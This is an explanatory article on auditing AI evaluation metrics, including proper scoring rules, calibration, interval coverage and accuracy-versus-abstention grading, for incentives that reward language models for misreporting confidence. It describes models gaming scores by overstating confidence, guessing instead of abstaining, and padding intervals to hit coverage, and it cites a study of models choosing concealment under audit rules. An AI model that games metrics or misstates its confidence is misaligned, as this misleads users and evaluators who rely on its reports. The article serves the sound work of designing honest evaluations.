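# Auditing AI evaluation metrics for incentives to misreport

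## Honest reports and the scores that reward them

An evaluation metric is a rule that turns the output of an AI system into a number. Developers use these numbers to train systems, choose which version to release, and rank competing systems. Some metrics reward a system for reporting what it takes to be true. Others reward guessing, exaggeration, hedging or padding, and auditing a metric's incentives is a way to find out which kind it is. For example, a language model might be 70% sure that its answer to a question is right and have to state its confidence. If the metric penalizes the model by the distance between its stated confidence and the truth (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), the model does better on average by stating 100% than by stating 70%.

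The *report* is whatever the metric scores. Here it is a stated probability; elsewhere it is an answer, an "I don't know", a text, or a model that a company enters in a ranking. The *belief* is the probability that the reporter assigns to an outcome, or to its answer being correct. An *honest report* states that belief, or does what the instructions ask given that belief. Nobody knows the outcome when the report is submitted, so we compare reports by *expected score*, which is the average of the scores a report would get under each outcome, weighted by the believed probability of that outcome. The *best response* is the report with the best expected score, given the belief and the scoring rule. The *misreport gain* is the expected score of the best response minus that of the honest report, or the reverse when the metric is an error and lower is better.

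### Why squaring the error changes the best report

The absolute error is |p − y|, where p is the stated probability and y is the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). If the belief b is 0.7, the honest report of 0.7 has an error of 0.3 when the answer is right and 0.7 when it is wrong, so its expected error is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. A report of 1 has an error of 0 with probability 0.7 and an error of 1 with probability 0.3, so its expected error is 0.30. The misreport gain is therefore 0.12.

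The expected error is b(1 − p) + (1 − b)p. At b = 0.7 this equals 0.7 − 0.4p, which falls as p rises, so reporting p = 1 does better than any milder exaggeration. The best report is 1 for any belief above one half and 0 for any belief below it. *Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) works through this example, and machine-learning researchers use the same rule under the name mean absolute error.

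Squaring the error removes the incentive to exaggerate. The honest report now has an expected error of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while the report of 1 still has 0.30. Honest reporting is best for every belief b. A report of p has an expected squared error of b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p², whose derivative with respect to p is −2b(1 − p) + 2(1 − b)p = 2(p − b). The derivative is negative when p is below b and positive when p is above it, so the error is smallest at p = b. The expected squared error also equals (p − b)² + b(1 − b). The second term is uncertainty that no report can remove, and the first is the error added by misreporting, which is 0.3² = 0.09 for the report of 1. Raising the report from 0.9 to 1 shows why squaring works. It reduces the squared error by 0.01 if the answer is right and increases it by 0.19 if the answer is wrong, whereas the absolute error falls or rises by the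 same 0.1.

The squared error is called the *Brier score*, after a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained that existing ways of checking forecasts led forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", because it is often easier to analyze the score than the weather. He wrote that under the squared score, a forecaster is "fooling nobody but himself" if he gives only probabilities of zero or one without the skill to justify them.

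Statisticians call a score for a single probability report *proper* if no report beats the honest one in expectation, and *strictly proper* if every other report does worse. The Brier score is strictly proper, and the absolute error is improper. The zero-one score is proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on whether the report is on the correct side of one half. Someone who believes the probability is 0.7 gets the same score for reporting 0.51, 0.7 or 1, and so has no incentive to choose the honest report over the other two.

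The other standard strictly proper score is the *logarithmic score*, the natural logarithm of the probability that the report gave to the outcome that occurred. Higher is better, and zero is perfect. Its expected value is b ln p + (1 − b) ln(1 − p), with derivative (b − p)/(p(1 − p)), so the peak is again at p = b. The model with a belief of 0.7 expects a score of −0.61 if it reports honestly, −0.76 if it states 90% and −1.39 if it states 99%. If it states 100%, it has a 30% chance of scoring minus infinity. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, compares this to a gambler who stakes the whole bank on one outcome, loses and is out of the game.

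The Brier score penalizes a small misstatement equally at every belief, while the logarithmic score penalizes it about 25 times as much near 99% as near 50%. The two scores can also disagree about who forecast better. In MacKay's example, Brazil beats Ghana at soccer after one forecaster gave Brazil's win, draw and loss probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and another gave 55%, 45% and 0%. The second forecaster gets the better logarithmic score because they gave the actual result more probability. The first gets a slightly better Brier score because the second put so much probability on a draw. Neither score gives forecasters a reason to report anything other than their beliefs, so propriety can't determine which score to use.

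There are infinitely many proper scores, and they all have the same general form. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy found this form for finitely many outcomes in 1956, and Savage made proper scores a foundation for the theory of subjective probability in 1971. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) prove the general form for outcomes of any kind, with a technical condition on infinite scores.

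A graph can show this for a yes-or-no event, with the belief on the horizontal axis and the expected score on the vertical, where higher is better. Each fixed report gives a straight line, from its score if the answer is "no" to its score if the answer is "yes". If honesty is optimal, the line for the report 0.7 must be the highest at the belief 0.7, and likewise for every other probability. An honest reporter's expected score therefore follows the upper edge of these lines, which is always convex, meaning that it bends upward like a bowl. The recipe reverses this by starting with any convex curve and drawing its tangent at the reported probability. The tangent's heights at the two ends are the payoffs for "no" and "yes". For the Brier score with its sign flipped, the curve is b² − b. Its tangent at 0.7 ends at −0.49 on the left and −0.09 on the right, which are the squared errors of a 70%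 report with their signs flipped. If the curve has no straight stretches, the score is strictly proper.

For a score to reward honesty, an honest reporter's expected score must be a convex function of their belief b, and the line showing a fixed report's expected score at each belief must be tangent to that curve where the belief equals the report. Under absolute error the curve is −2b(1 − b), which is convex. Brehmer and Gneiting point out that the Brier score has the same curve when it adds up the squared errors for "yes" and "no". But under absolute error the line for a report of 0.7 has slope 0.4, while the curve has slope 0.8 at that point. The line therefore crosses the curve, and at some beliefs a report of 0.7 has a higher expected score than an honest one.

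All of this assumes that the reporter wants to maximize the score itself. MacKay's department ran a forecasting tournament that used a proper score but gave the prize to whoever came first. MacKay was leading with a few matches to go, so he submitted more cautious probabilities than he had calculated to keep the runner-up from overtaking him.

### Calibration is something else

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid calls a forecaster well calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the events given a 30% probability happen in the long run. Calibration is a natural requirement for a forecaster, but it is easy to mistake for honesty or skill. Dawid mentions a forecaster who states the long-run frequency of rain every day, which is calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet.

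A language model can use the same trick. Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy questions, which the model gets right 90% of the time, and hard ones, which it gets right 50% of the time, and the model can tell them apart. Its *base rate*, the overall share it gets right, is 70%. The model is calibrated if it states 90% on the easy questions and 50% on the hard ones, but it is also calibrated if it states 70% on everything. Only the first set of reports helps a user decide which answers to check.

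The Brier score does distinguish them, at 0.17 for the honest reports and 0.21 for the constant 70%. MacKay gives the standard breakdown, in which reports are grouped by stated probability and the average squared error equals uncertainty minus resolution plus reliability. Uncertainty is f(1 − f), where f is the base rate, and is 0.21 here. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's frequency and the base rate, which is 0.04 for the honest reports and zero for the constant one. Reliability, despite its name, is a penalty for miscalibration. It is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and its observed frequency, and is zero in both cases. A test of calibration alone leaves out resolution, the only term on which the two sets of reports differ.

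A low Brier score doesn't show that a model is calibrated either. The honest model above scores 0.17 however many questions it answers, because it remains unsure about them. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) excludes proper scores from the acceptable calibration measures because such a measure should approach zero, on average, as questions accumulate for a forecaster who states the right probabilities. The usual measures that meet this requirement, including the popular expected calibration error, have a worse problem. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) shows that they can make a forecaster look better calibrated for stating the base rate than for stating the true probabilities.

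### What an incentive means for a model

An AI model has an incentive to misreport if some process favors higher-scoring outputs and misreports score higher. The model need not wish to deceive anyone. Reinforcement learning is the clearest example of such a process. The model produces many outputs, the training program scores them, and each update makes the higher-scoring kinds more likely. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains confident falsehoods this way. Developers optimize models to do well on tests, and on most tests guessing scores better than admitting uncertainty.

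In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the reward directly by training a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. One version earned a point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. It got 63.0% right, and the confidence it stated when asked had an average squared error of 0.37. A model with the same accuracy that always stated 100% confidence would have the same error. A second version, whose reward also included the Brier score, got 62.1% right, with a squared error of 0.21.

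The comparison shows that changing the score changes the reports with little loss of accuracy. It is weaker evidence that the correctness-only reward taught the model to exaggerate its confidence. That reward did not depend on stated confidence, and the model was badly overconfident before this training, with a squared error of 0.53. On six other sets of questions, though, correctness-only training raised the error from 0.41 to 0.46.

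Selection has the same effect without any learning. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training and keep the one that does best on some benchmark. Two checkpoints might have identical knowledge and be 70% sure of every answer, but one reports 70% and the other reports 100%. On a benchmark that uses absolute error, their average errors are about 0.42 and 0.30. The developer keeps the checkpoint that exaggerates because its error is lower, probably without noticing how the two differ. This is why *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (2026) warns that a metric's agreement with human ratings is no longer enough once people optimize for it.

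Unlike checkpoints, companies can misreport strategically. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) describes a ranking system that asks each developer to rank its own models. It also describes a developer who gains by ranking the slightly worse of two models first, because that model has a real chance of topping a separate leaderboard and noisy estimates for the better model could lower the worse one's position.

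A finished model may not work out the best response to a scoring rule for itself. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had language models choose between truthful and distorted reports about the factors behind an answer. When the expected payoff was printed beside each option, the models switched almost completely between concealment and truth as the auditing rule changed. They were much worse at finding the option with the highest expected payoff when given only a description of the rule. Current models may therefore miss an incentive that training or selection would still exploit.

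### Misreporting, error and lack of skill

A model misreports when it states a confidence other than the one it holds. Being wrong after stating 70% is not misreporting, since a model with well-calibrated beliefs will be wrong on about 30% of such answers. A model that assigns 90% to its answers and says so is also reporting honestly, even if only 60% of them are right. If a model cannot tell easy questions from hard ones, it is honest to state its base rate of 70% on every question, but a model that can tell them apart misreports if it does the same.

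So the reports alone don't show whether a model misreports; that also depends on the belief behind them. Damani and colleagues argue in a footnote that a predictor short of information or computing power can be uncertain in the subjective sense, so a model can be 70% sure even when the question has a fixed answer. That is enough for auditing a metric, which means taking the belief as given and finding which report scores best.

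Showing that a particular model misreports requires evidence about what it believes. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) provides some. It trained a model with a reward of 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one, where p is the stated confidence. This is one point for being right minus the squared error, the same reward that Damani and colleagues used. Before training, the model was confident when it was wrong. Afterward it was unsure when wrong, and its reasoning was no less accurate. From the model's internal states, the paper concludes that the signal separating good answers from bad was already present before this training, which mainly changed how the model expressed that signal as a number. That fits misreporting better than ignorance, at least for this model. A model without the signal could have stated the same high confidence on the same wrong answers and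 received equally bad scores.

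## Setting up the audit

Suppose a developer gives several language models ten questions with numerical answers, such as the population of Montreal in 2027. For each question, a model must state a 90% interval, a lower and an upper bound that should contain the true value with 90% probability. The developer then calculates each model's *coverage*, the share of true values that fall inside their intervals, and keeps the model whose coverage is closest to 90%. The target is 90% because a model that estimates its uncertainty accurately should produce intervals that contain about nine in ten true values. Before calculating anything, the developer should settle six questions whose answers determine whether this metric rewards honest intervals.

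### Six questions to settle first

An audit starts by identifying what is optimizing the score. This may be the model deciding at test time what to say, a training process that reinforces whatever scores well, a developer choosing which model to submit, or, where people grade the answers, a rater. These optimizers have different options and abilities. Training can exploit an incentive that the model would miss, and developers can affect the score in ways that go beyond any single answer. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues describe a developer who gains by training narrowly for the tasks on a benchmark, at the expense of useful skills that the benchmark leaves out; the resulting model may still answer every question honestly.

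The next step is to list the reports the optimizer can submit, including ones that nobody would submit in good faith. The developer also checks whether a bound can be infinite and whether an interval can contain only impossible values, such as a population between −2 and −1. If the developer compares the honest interval only with slightly wider and slightly narrower ones, the audit will miss the reports that score best.

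The honest report depends on the instructions, which are often vague. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked models for 90% intervals on quantities in the news. When they left the 90% out of the prompt, the intervals from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 contained 68% of the true values instead of 75%. An auditor can't tell whether those intervals were misreports, because a request for an interval with no stated level has no honest answer. Even when the prompt states a level, several intervals can be honest. If a model assigns equal probability to every value from 0 to 100, it can report 5 to 95, 0 to 90 or 10 to 100, since each contains 90% of the probability.

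The best response also depends on what the reporter knows about the scoring rule, which evaluators sometimes deliberately withhold. Truong and colleagues show that if the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer has no reason to train for anything else. If the evaluator instead draws one task at random from an unpublished set, the developer's best response is to do well on average across all the tasks that might be drawn. This benefit fades over repeated rounds, as the published results reveal which tasks the evaluator uses. If a metric is safe only because people don't know how it works, it needs another audit once they find out.

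The timing of feedback matters because a reporter who sees each result before making the next report can use later reports to correct a running average. For example, after nine hits in a row, the reporter can bring coverage to exactly 90% by deliberately giving an interval that cannot contain the next outcome.

Finally, the auditor should find out which number people act on. A score that rewards honesty on each question can stop doing so when somebody pools, normalizes or ranks the results. This can happen when a prize goes to first place, as in MacKay's forecasting tournament, or when there is a pass mark. Suppose a model passes a question if its squared error is below 0.05. If it believes an answer is 70% likely to be right and reports 70%, its error is either 0.09 or 0.49, so it never passes. If it reports 80%, its error is 0.04 when the answer is right, so it expects to pass 70% of the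 time. An audit of the squared error alone would miss this incentive to exaggerate.

### Coverage on paper

An audit on paper checks, for every belief the reporter could hold, whether honesty is a best response. It needs only the scoring formula. A metric is *strictly truthful* if the honest report beats every other report, whatever the belief. It is *indifferent* if no report beats the honest one but some misreport ties with it, as happens under the zero-one score. Other pressures, such as users' preference for confident answers, can then lead the reporter to misreport without lowering its score. A metric is *approximately truthful* if misreports can gain something but never more than a stated margin or factor, and *untruthful* if they can gain more.

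The margin needs care, because a small gain can encourage a large misstatement. Suppose a developer subtracts 0.01 from the squared error whenever the stated probability is above 90%. A misreport can then gain at most 0.01. But a model with a belief of 81% still does better by stating slightly over 90%, since that adds only about 0.008 to its expected squared error.

Coverage is untruthful by any reasonable margin. A model can give unlimited intervals, from minus infinity to infinity, on nine questions and an impossible interval on the tenth. Its coverage is then exactly 90% whatever the true values are. If an honest model's intervals each catch the true value with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, it gets exactly nine out of ten only 39% of the time, and its coverage misses the target by about 7 percentage points on average. The misreport gain is therefore about 7 percentage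 points, for intervals that give the developer no information. If the developer prefers higher coverage instead, a model can score 100% by giving ten unlimited intervals.

Researchers know this trick from conformal prediction, a family of methods that adjust prediction sets until they reach a target coverage. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes a "Trivial Predictor" that cycles through infinite and empty sets in the right proportion, as a baseline for checking coverage metrics. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a random version. For 90% coverage, it would return every possible value with 90% probability and nothing otherwise. It has the right coverage on both easy and hard questions, so checking each group separately wouldn't expose it. Banning infinite bounds wouldn't help much, because extremely wide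 finite ones work almost as well.

### Charging for width

The usual fix is the *interval score*, which the statistician Robert Winkler introduced in 1972. It equals the width of the interval plus, if the true value falls outside, 2/α times the distance from the true value to the nearest endpoint. Lower scores are better. α is the share of misses that the instructions allow, so for 90% intervals it is 0.1 and the multiplier is 20. If the interval runs from 20 to 60 and the true value is 63, the score is 40 + 20 × 3 = 100.

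The multiplier determines where the best bounds lie. Raising the upper bound slightly adds the extra width to the score, but reduces the penalty by 20 times that amount if the true value lies above the bound. This lowers the expected score as long as the model assigns a probability of more than 1/20, or 5%, to values above the bound. The same argument applies at the lower end, so the best interval leaves out 5% of the probability on each side. For the model that assigns equal probability to every value from 0 to 100, this is the interval from 5 to 95, with an expected score of 95. The expected score is 100 for the interval from 0 to 100, 175 for the interval from 25 to 75, and infinite for an unlimited interval.

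The interval from 0 to 90 also has an expected score of 100, although it contains 90% of the probability. The instructions must therefore specify the *equal-tailed* interval, which is equally likely to miss on either side. With that instruction, the interval score is strictly truthful for any belief with a finite average. The prompt in *QuantSightBench* asks for a 90% interval with a lower, median and upper value but doesn't mention equal tails, so a model could follow it honestly and still get a worse score than necessary.

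No other score would make the looser instruction work. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, show that a score can't make every 90% interval a best response and every other interval a worse one. Suppose interval A contains 90% of the probability under two different beliefs, while interval B contains 95% under one and 85% under the other. A must then have the better expected score under both beliefs. It must also have the better expected score for someone who gives the two beliefs equal weight, because that person's expected score for each interval is the average of its expected scores under the two beliefs. But for that person B also contains exactly 90%, so it should tie with A. Brehmer and Gneiting also prove that in practically relevant settings no score works for the shortest 90% interval, which is probably what most users want.

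Normalizing interval scores can restore the incentive to misreport. The scores depend on units and scale, so a miss on a country's population swamps a miss on a percentage. Dividing each score by the true value reduces this imbalance but can reward a dishonest interval. Suppose a model thinks the answer is either 10 or 1,000, with equal probability. Its honest interval, from 10 to 1,000, has an expected interval score of 990, while an interval from 10 to 10 has an expected score of 9,900 (lower is better). After the division, the expected scores are about 50 for the honest interval and 9.9 for the single point, so the model does best by reporting only 10. Qin and Andriushchenko avoid this by taking logarithms of the bounds and the true value before scoring. Logarithms preserve order, so the bounds that leave out 5% on each side are still the best ones.

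Some developers already penalize wide intervals in training. *Can Tabular Foundation Models Amortize Statistical Inference?* (2026) describes a reward that combines coverage with several terms for interval length, because its designers expected that rewarding coverage alone might encourage excessively wide intervals.

### Estimating what a model believes

An auditor can work out on paper what a metric rewards. An empirical audit tests an actual model, and the auditor needs an estimate of that model's belief to calculate its misreport gain.

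A model's stated confidence is the easiest estimate of its belief to collect, but it is often the report being audited. If the auditor treats that report as the belief, every model counts as honest by definition, so the estimate has to come from a separate conversation in which nothing depends on the score. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) check such statements against decisions. They ask a model how likely a patient is to have some condition and, separately, what to do about the patient. If the decision helps predict the true diagnosis after they account for the stated probability, then that probability left out information the model had. They found some such information across four medical settings, but little for the strongest models.

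Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave each model 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, the social deduction game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They then inferred a single hidden number for each case and tested how well it predicted the model's answers and decisions. For the best models, one stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses together. Stated probabilities did much worse for weak models. Stated confidence therefore seems a reasonable estimate of a strong model's belief, at least when nothing rewards exaggeration.

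An auditor can use token probabilities without asking the model how confident it is. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each, so an auditor can calculate how likely the model was to give its answer. But this likelihood depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept the answers of five open models fixed and changed only that text. The average token score was 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had produced the answers. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, changing the text reversed whether token probabilities or stated confidence looked better calibrated. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) found little to no correlation between token probabilities and stated confidence for two models doing machine translation.

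Another approach is to ask the same question many times and count how often each answer appears. For numerical questions, the spread of the answers gives an interval. But a model can be consistent without being confident. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) looked at 81 questions that the small open model Qwen2.5-7B still got wrong when asked again, even in a fresh conversation. When allowed to abstain, the model did so on 94% of these questions. It also abstained on 62% of the questions it had consistently got right, so abstentions aren't a clean measure of doubt either.

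A *probe* is a small statistical model that predicts, from a language model's internal activations, whether its answer is right. Probes are often better calibrated than the model's stated confidence. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a forecasting model was right only 70% of the time when it stated 93% confidence. Its *expected calibration error*, the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, was 0.093, compared with 0.044 for a probe. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes did better than stated confidence in all three domains it tested. According to *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), activations encode accuracy and stated confidence in nearly perpendicular directions, so a model's stated confidence could easily diverge from what it has encoded about its accuracy.

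The probe's reading may not be the model's belief, so a gap between that reading and the model's report may not be a misreport. Yamin and colleagues point out that training the probe on the correct answers, as the auditor does, brings in outside information, and that the probe may use something the model doesn't. Tran trained a probe on first answers, left it unchanged, and found that its reading for Qwen2.5-7B rose both when the model stuck to a wrong answer and when it switched to the right one. The reading seemed to track whether the model was keeping an answer more than whether the answer was true. This result had some support in a second model but did not hold up on new questions for four others.

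Because these estimates differ so much, an auditor should use at least two of them and hesitate to call something a misreport if it shows up under only one.

### Telling a gain from noise

Auditors also have a limited number of questions. The standard approach is to score the honest and the altered report on the same questions, take the difference on each, and compare the average difference with its standard error. The standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of questions. Under the absolute error, a model with a belief of 70% gains 0.12 on average by stating 100%. The error on each question falls or rises by 0.3, so the standard deviation is about 0.27. With 10 questions, the standard error is about 0.09, and a gain of 0.12 could easily be luck. With 100 questions, the standard error is under 0.03, and the gain is more than four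 times that.

*Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* applies a paired test of this kind to manipulated texts. It also divides the average change by the typical spread of the scores to compare metrics on different scales. A metric passes if the test shows no significant increase in score. This is a weak standard, because any metric can pass if the sample is small enough. A stricter auditor sets a margin in advance and passes the metric only if the whole confidence interval for the increase lies below it.

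Ruling out an effect can take hundreds of questions per model. Tran reports an experiment on how often models correct persistent errors when nobody supplies an answer, with a limit of 15% set in advance. Every observed rate in the planned replications was below the limit, but ruling out a true rate of 15% took a later run with about 300 questions per model, and the result for one type of prompt was still uncertain. An auditor who tries many misreports and keeps the best one should also retest it on new questions, because its lead is usually partly luck.

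### The intervals that language models give

Language models don't seem to have learned the coverage trick, since their intervals are much too narrow. None of the 11 models that Qin and Andriushchenko tested on 1,000 forecasting questions reached 90% coverage. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, and DeepSeek v3.2 was last with 61.5%. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) asked 11 models for 95% intervals on population statistics such as the prevalence of health conditions, and these contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. Coverage and the interval score can also rank models differently. In *QuantSightBench*, GPT-5.1 had slightly lower coverage than GPT-5.4 but a clearly better logarithmic interval score, because it concentrated its intervals around plausible values.

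An honest model with overconfident beliefs would also state narrow intervals, so narrow intervals don't prove misreporting. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) compared stated intervals with an estimate of the model's underlying beliefs, using questions that ask for the nearest power of ten. GPT-4o-mini's stated 90% intervals contained 63% of the true values, while intervals built from its token probabilities contained 85%. This gap suggests that the model was less sure than it said, but the token-based intervals had a worse interval score (33.3 against 27.9), so their width or distant misses outweighed the gain in coverage. At the 95% and 99% levels, the token-based intervals had both better coverage and better scores. I wouldn't call these results a clear case of misreporting.

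A newer kind of probe might give a clearer answer. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) trains probes to predict the percentiles of the numbers that a model would produce if sampled many times. The probes are trained on the model's own answers, not the correct ones, so they can't add information about the world that the model lacks. An auditor could compare the predicted 5th and 95th percentiles with the model's stated interval.

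## Checking scores for answers, errors and abstentions

Most benchmarks let the model either answer or abstain, rather than asking for an interval or a probability, so the audit has to check which option scores better. Suppose the model assigns probability b to its best answer being right. Under plain *accuracy*, the share of all questions that the model gets right, a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and an abstention both earn nothing. The expected score is b for answering and 0 for abstaining, so the model should answer however small b is.

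Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that abstaining is never optimal under right-or-wrong grading. The model may not know which answer the grader will accept, but the grader accepts at least one and never accepts an abstention, so the probabilities the model assigns to each possible answer being right add up to at least 1. Because there are finitely many possible answers, at least one has a positive probability of being right, and giving that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining. The proof doesn't cover questions whose correct answer is "unknown". The bias test BBQ has many such questions, including one that asks who probably planted a bomb when the only clue is that a Christian and a Muslim both ran from the scene.

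Whether a guess is a misreport depends on the instructions. If the prompt tells the model to guess when unsure, guessing is honest and accuracy is a truthful metric. If the prompt asks for an answer only above 75% confidence, a model with 60% confidence in its answer should abstain. Under accuracy, its misreport gain from answering is 0.6, and the gain from a blind guess among four options is 0.25.

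Models face this choice often, because some facts follow no learnable pattern. Kalai and colleagues show that training a model to predict text produces errors on such facts even if the text contains no mistakes. In their simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can teach the model to abstain instead, but a developer who selects models by accuracy will tend to reject one that does.

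### What the main benchmarks reward

To find out how common this incentive is, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential evaluations from four leaderboards in mid-2025. They included the science test GPQA, the programming test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. Only WildBench gave even minimal credit for admitting uncertainty. It uses language models to grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. A reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with problems such as factual errors gets 5 or 6, so an invented answer could still score higher than "I don't know".

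The ten tests are prominent ones, not a random sample, but scoring by accuracy remains common. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, still scores HLE-Diamond, a newer version of Humanity's Last Exam, by the share of right answers, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

Accuracy can favor the less reliable model. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the questions right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the other 63.2%. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. Accuracy ranks o4-mini first, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

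The ranking changed when the prompt told both models that only right answers earned credit and that they should guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini then got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. The original gap seems to have come from o4-mini guessing more often, not from greater knowledge. GPT-5-mini answered an extra 62% of the questions but gained less than 6 percentage points of accuracy, so roughly one in ten of its extra guesses was right.

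### Penalizing wrong answers

The classic fix is to subtract L points for each wrong answer and leave abstentions at zero. If b is the model's probability that its answer is correct, answering has an expected score of b − L(1 − b). This is positive when b is greater than L/(1 + L), so the model should answer only if b is above that value, called the *correctness threshold*, t.

With a penalty of 3 for errors, the threshold for answering is 0.75. If a model's belief that its answer is correct is 0.6, its expected score from answering is 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6, so it should abstain and score 0. At a belief of 0.8, the expected score is 0.2, so it should answer. The threshold is 0.5 with a penalty of 1 and 0.9 with a penalty of 9.

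An evaluator can create the same incentive by rewarding abstentions. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention 0.75, the model with a belief of 0.6 has an expected score of 0.6 if it answers and 0.75 if it abstains. Subtracting the abstention score t from all three scores and dividing by 1 − t gives the penalty version. Kalai and colleagues mostly use rewards because they make the rule easier to see. If abstaining earns 75% credit, the model should answer when it is more than 75% sure.

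A small penalty for wrong answers changes the ranking on SimpleQA, with GPT-5-mini beating o4-mini at any penalty above about 0.08. At a penalty of 1, they score about −5 and −56 out of a possible 100, respectively. A model that abstained on every question would score 0, higher than both.

The repair works only if the penalty for wrong answers matches the confidence threshold in the instructions. If the prompt asks for 90% confidence but a wrong answer loses only 1 point, a model that is 60% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering instead of abstaining. Even when the two match, the score indicates only whether the model's confidence is above or below the threshold. With a 75% threshold, for example, a model that is 76% sure and one that is 99% sure should both answer.

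### Putting the rubric in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose *open rubrics*, which include the scoring rule with each question. Under a *closed rubric*, the model isn't told how errors will be scored. To compare the two kinds of rubric, they tested a simple method for reducing false answers on four leading models of the time, using SimpleQA. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the model gave its first answer; otherwise it abstained.

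The table gives the average score without the check and then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, closed rubric | Accuracy, open rubric | Penalty of 1, closed rubric | Penalty of 1, open rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
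| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered ordinary accuracy for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have dropped it. With open rubrics, the check raised every score, including those at penalties of 3 and 9.

The accuracy result is less impressive than it looks because it came from a different check. When the rubric said that errors carried no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained. The closed-rubric column shows that the check also improved scores under a penalty when the prompt didn't state the rule. An open rubric also lets one system do well at several penalties, by guessing when errors carry no penalty and abstaining when the penalty is high. Stating the rule helped some models even without the check. Grok 4's score at a penalty of 1 rose from 0.02 to 0.22.

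OpenAI has employed three of the four authors, and its GPT-5-mini looks better under abstention-friendly scoring than under accuracy. The choice of examples should therefore be treated with some care. However, the model that came out worse in the SimpleQA comparison was also OpenAI's, and the threshold derivation is easy to check.

The paper acknowledges that users rarely state a penalty when they ask a question. An open rubric can test whether a model adjusts to a stated penalty, but not how it responds when a user asks how many people an elevator can hold without mentioning one. An evaluator could keep the rubric closed and set a different penalty for each question based on how much harm an error would cause. That would test whether models recognize which errors are serious, but someone would have to put a number on each harm, and a model whose estimate of the harm differed could lose points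 even if it reported honestly.

### Whether models follow a stated threshold

An open rubric also works only if the model applies the rule. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether models do this, using short factual questions and 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should produce more abstentions.

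Moon also checked whether each model's decisions were consistent across thresholds, because the jump to 91% alone doesn't show that the models had become careful about uncertainty. A model whose belief stays the same should not abstain at 50% and then answer the same question at 90%. Without the extra line, a single version contradicted itself in this way on up to 40% of questions.

Moon tested whether models don't follow the threshold because they judge their own confidence poorly or because they don't apply the rule. The test showed each model its own answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The average score was 0.037, where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. The models failed to compare two numbers in the prompt, so judging their confidence better would not have helped much on its own.

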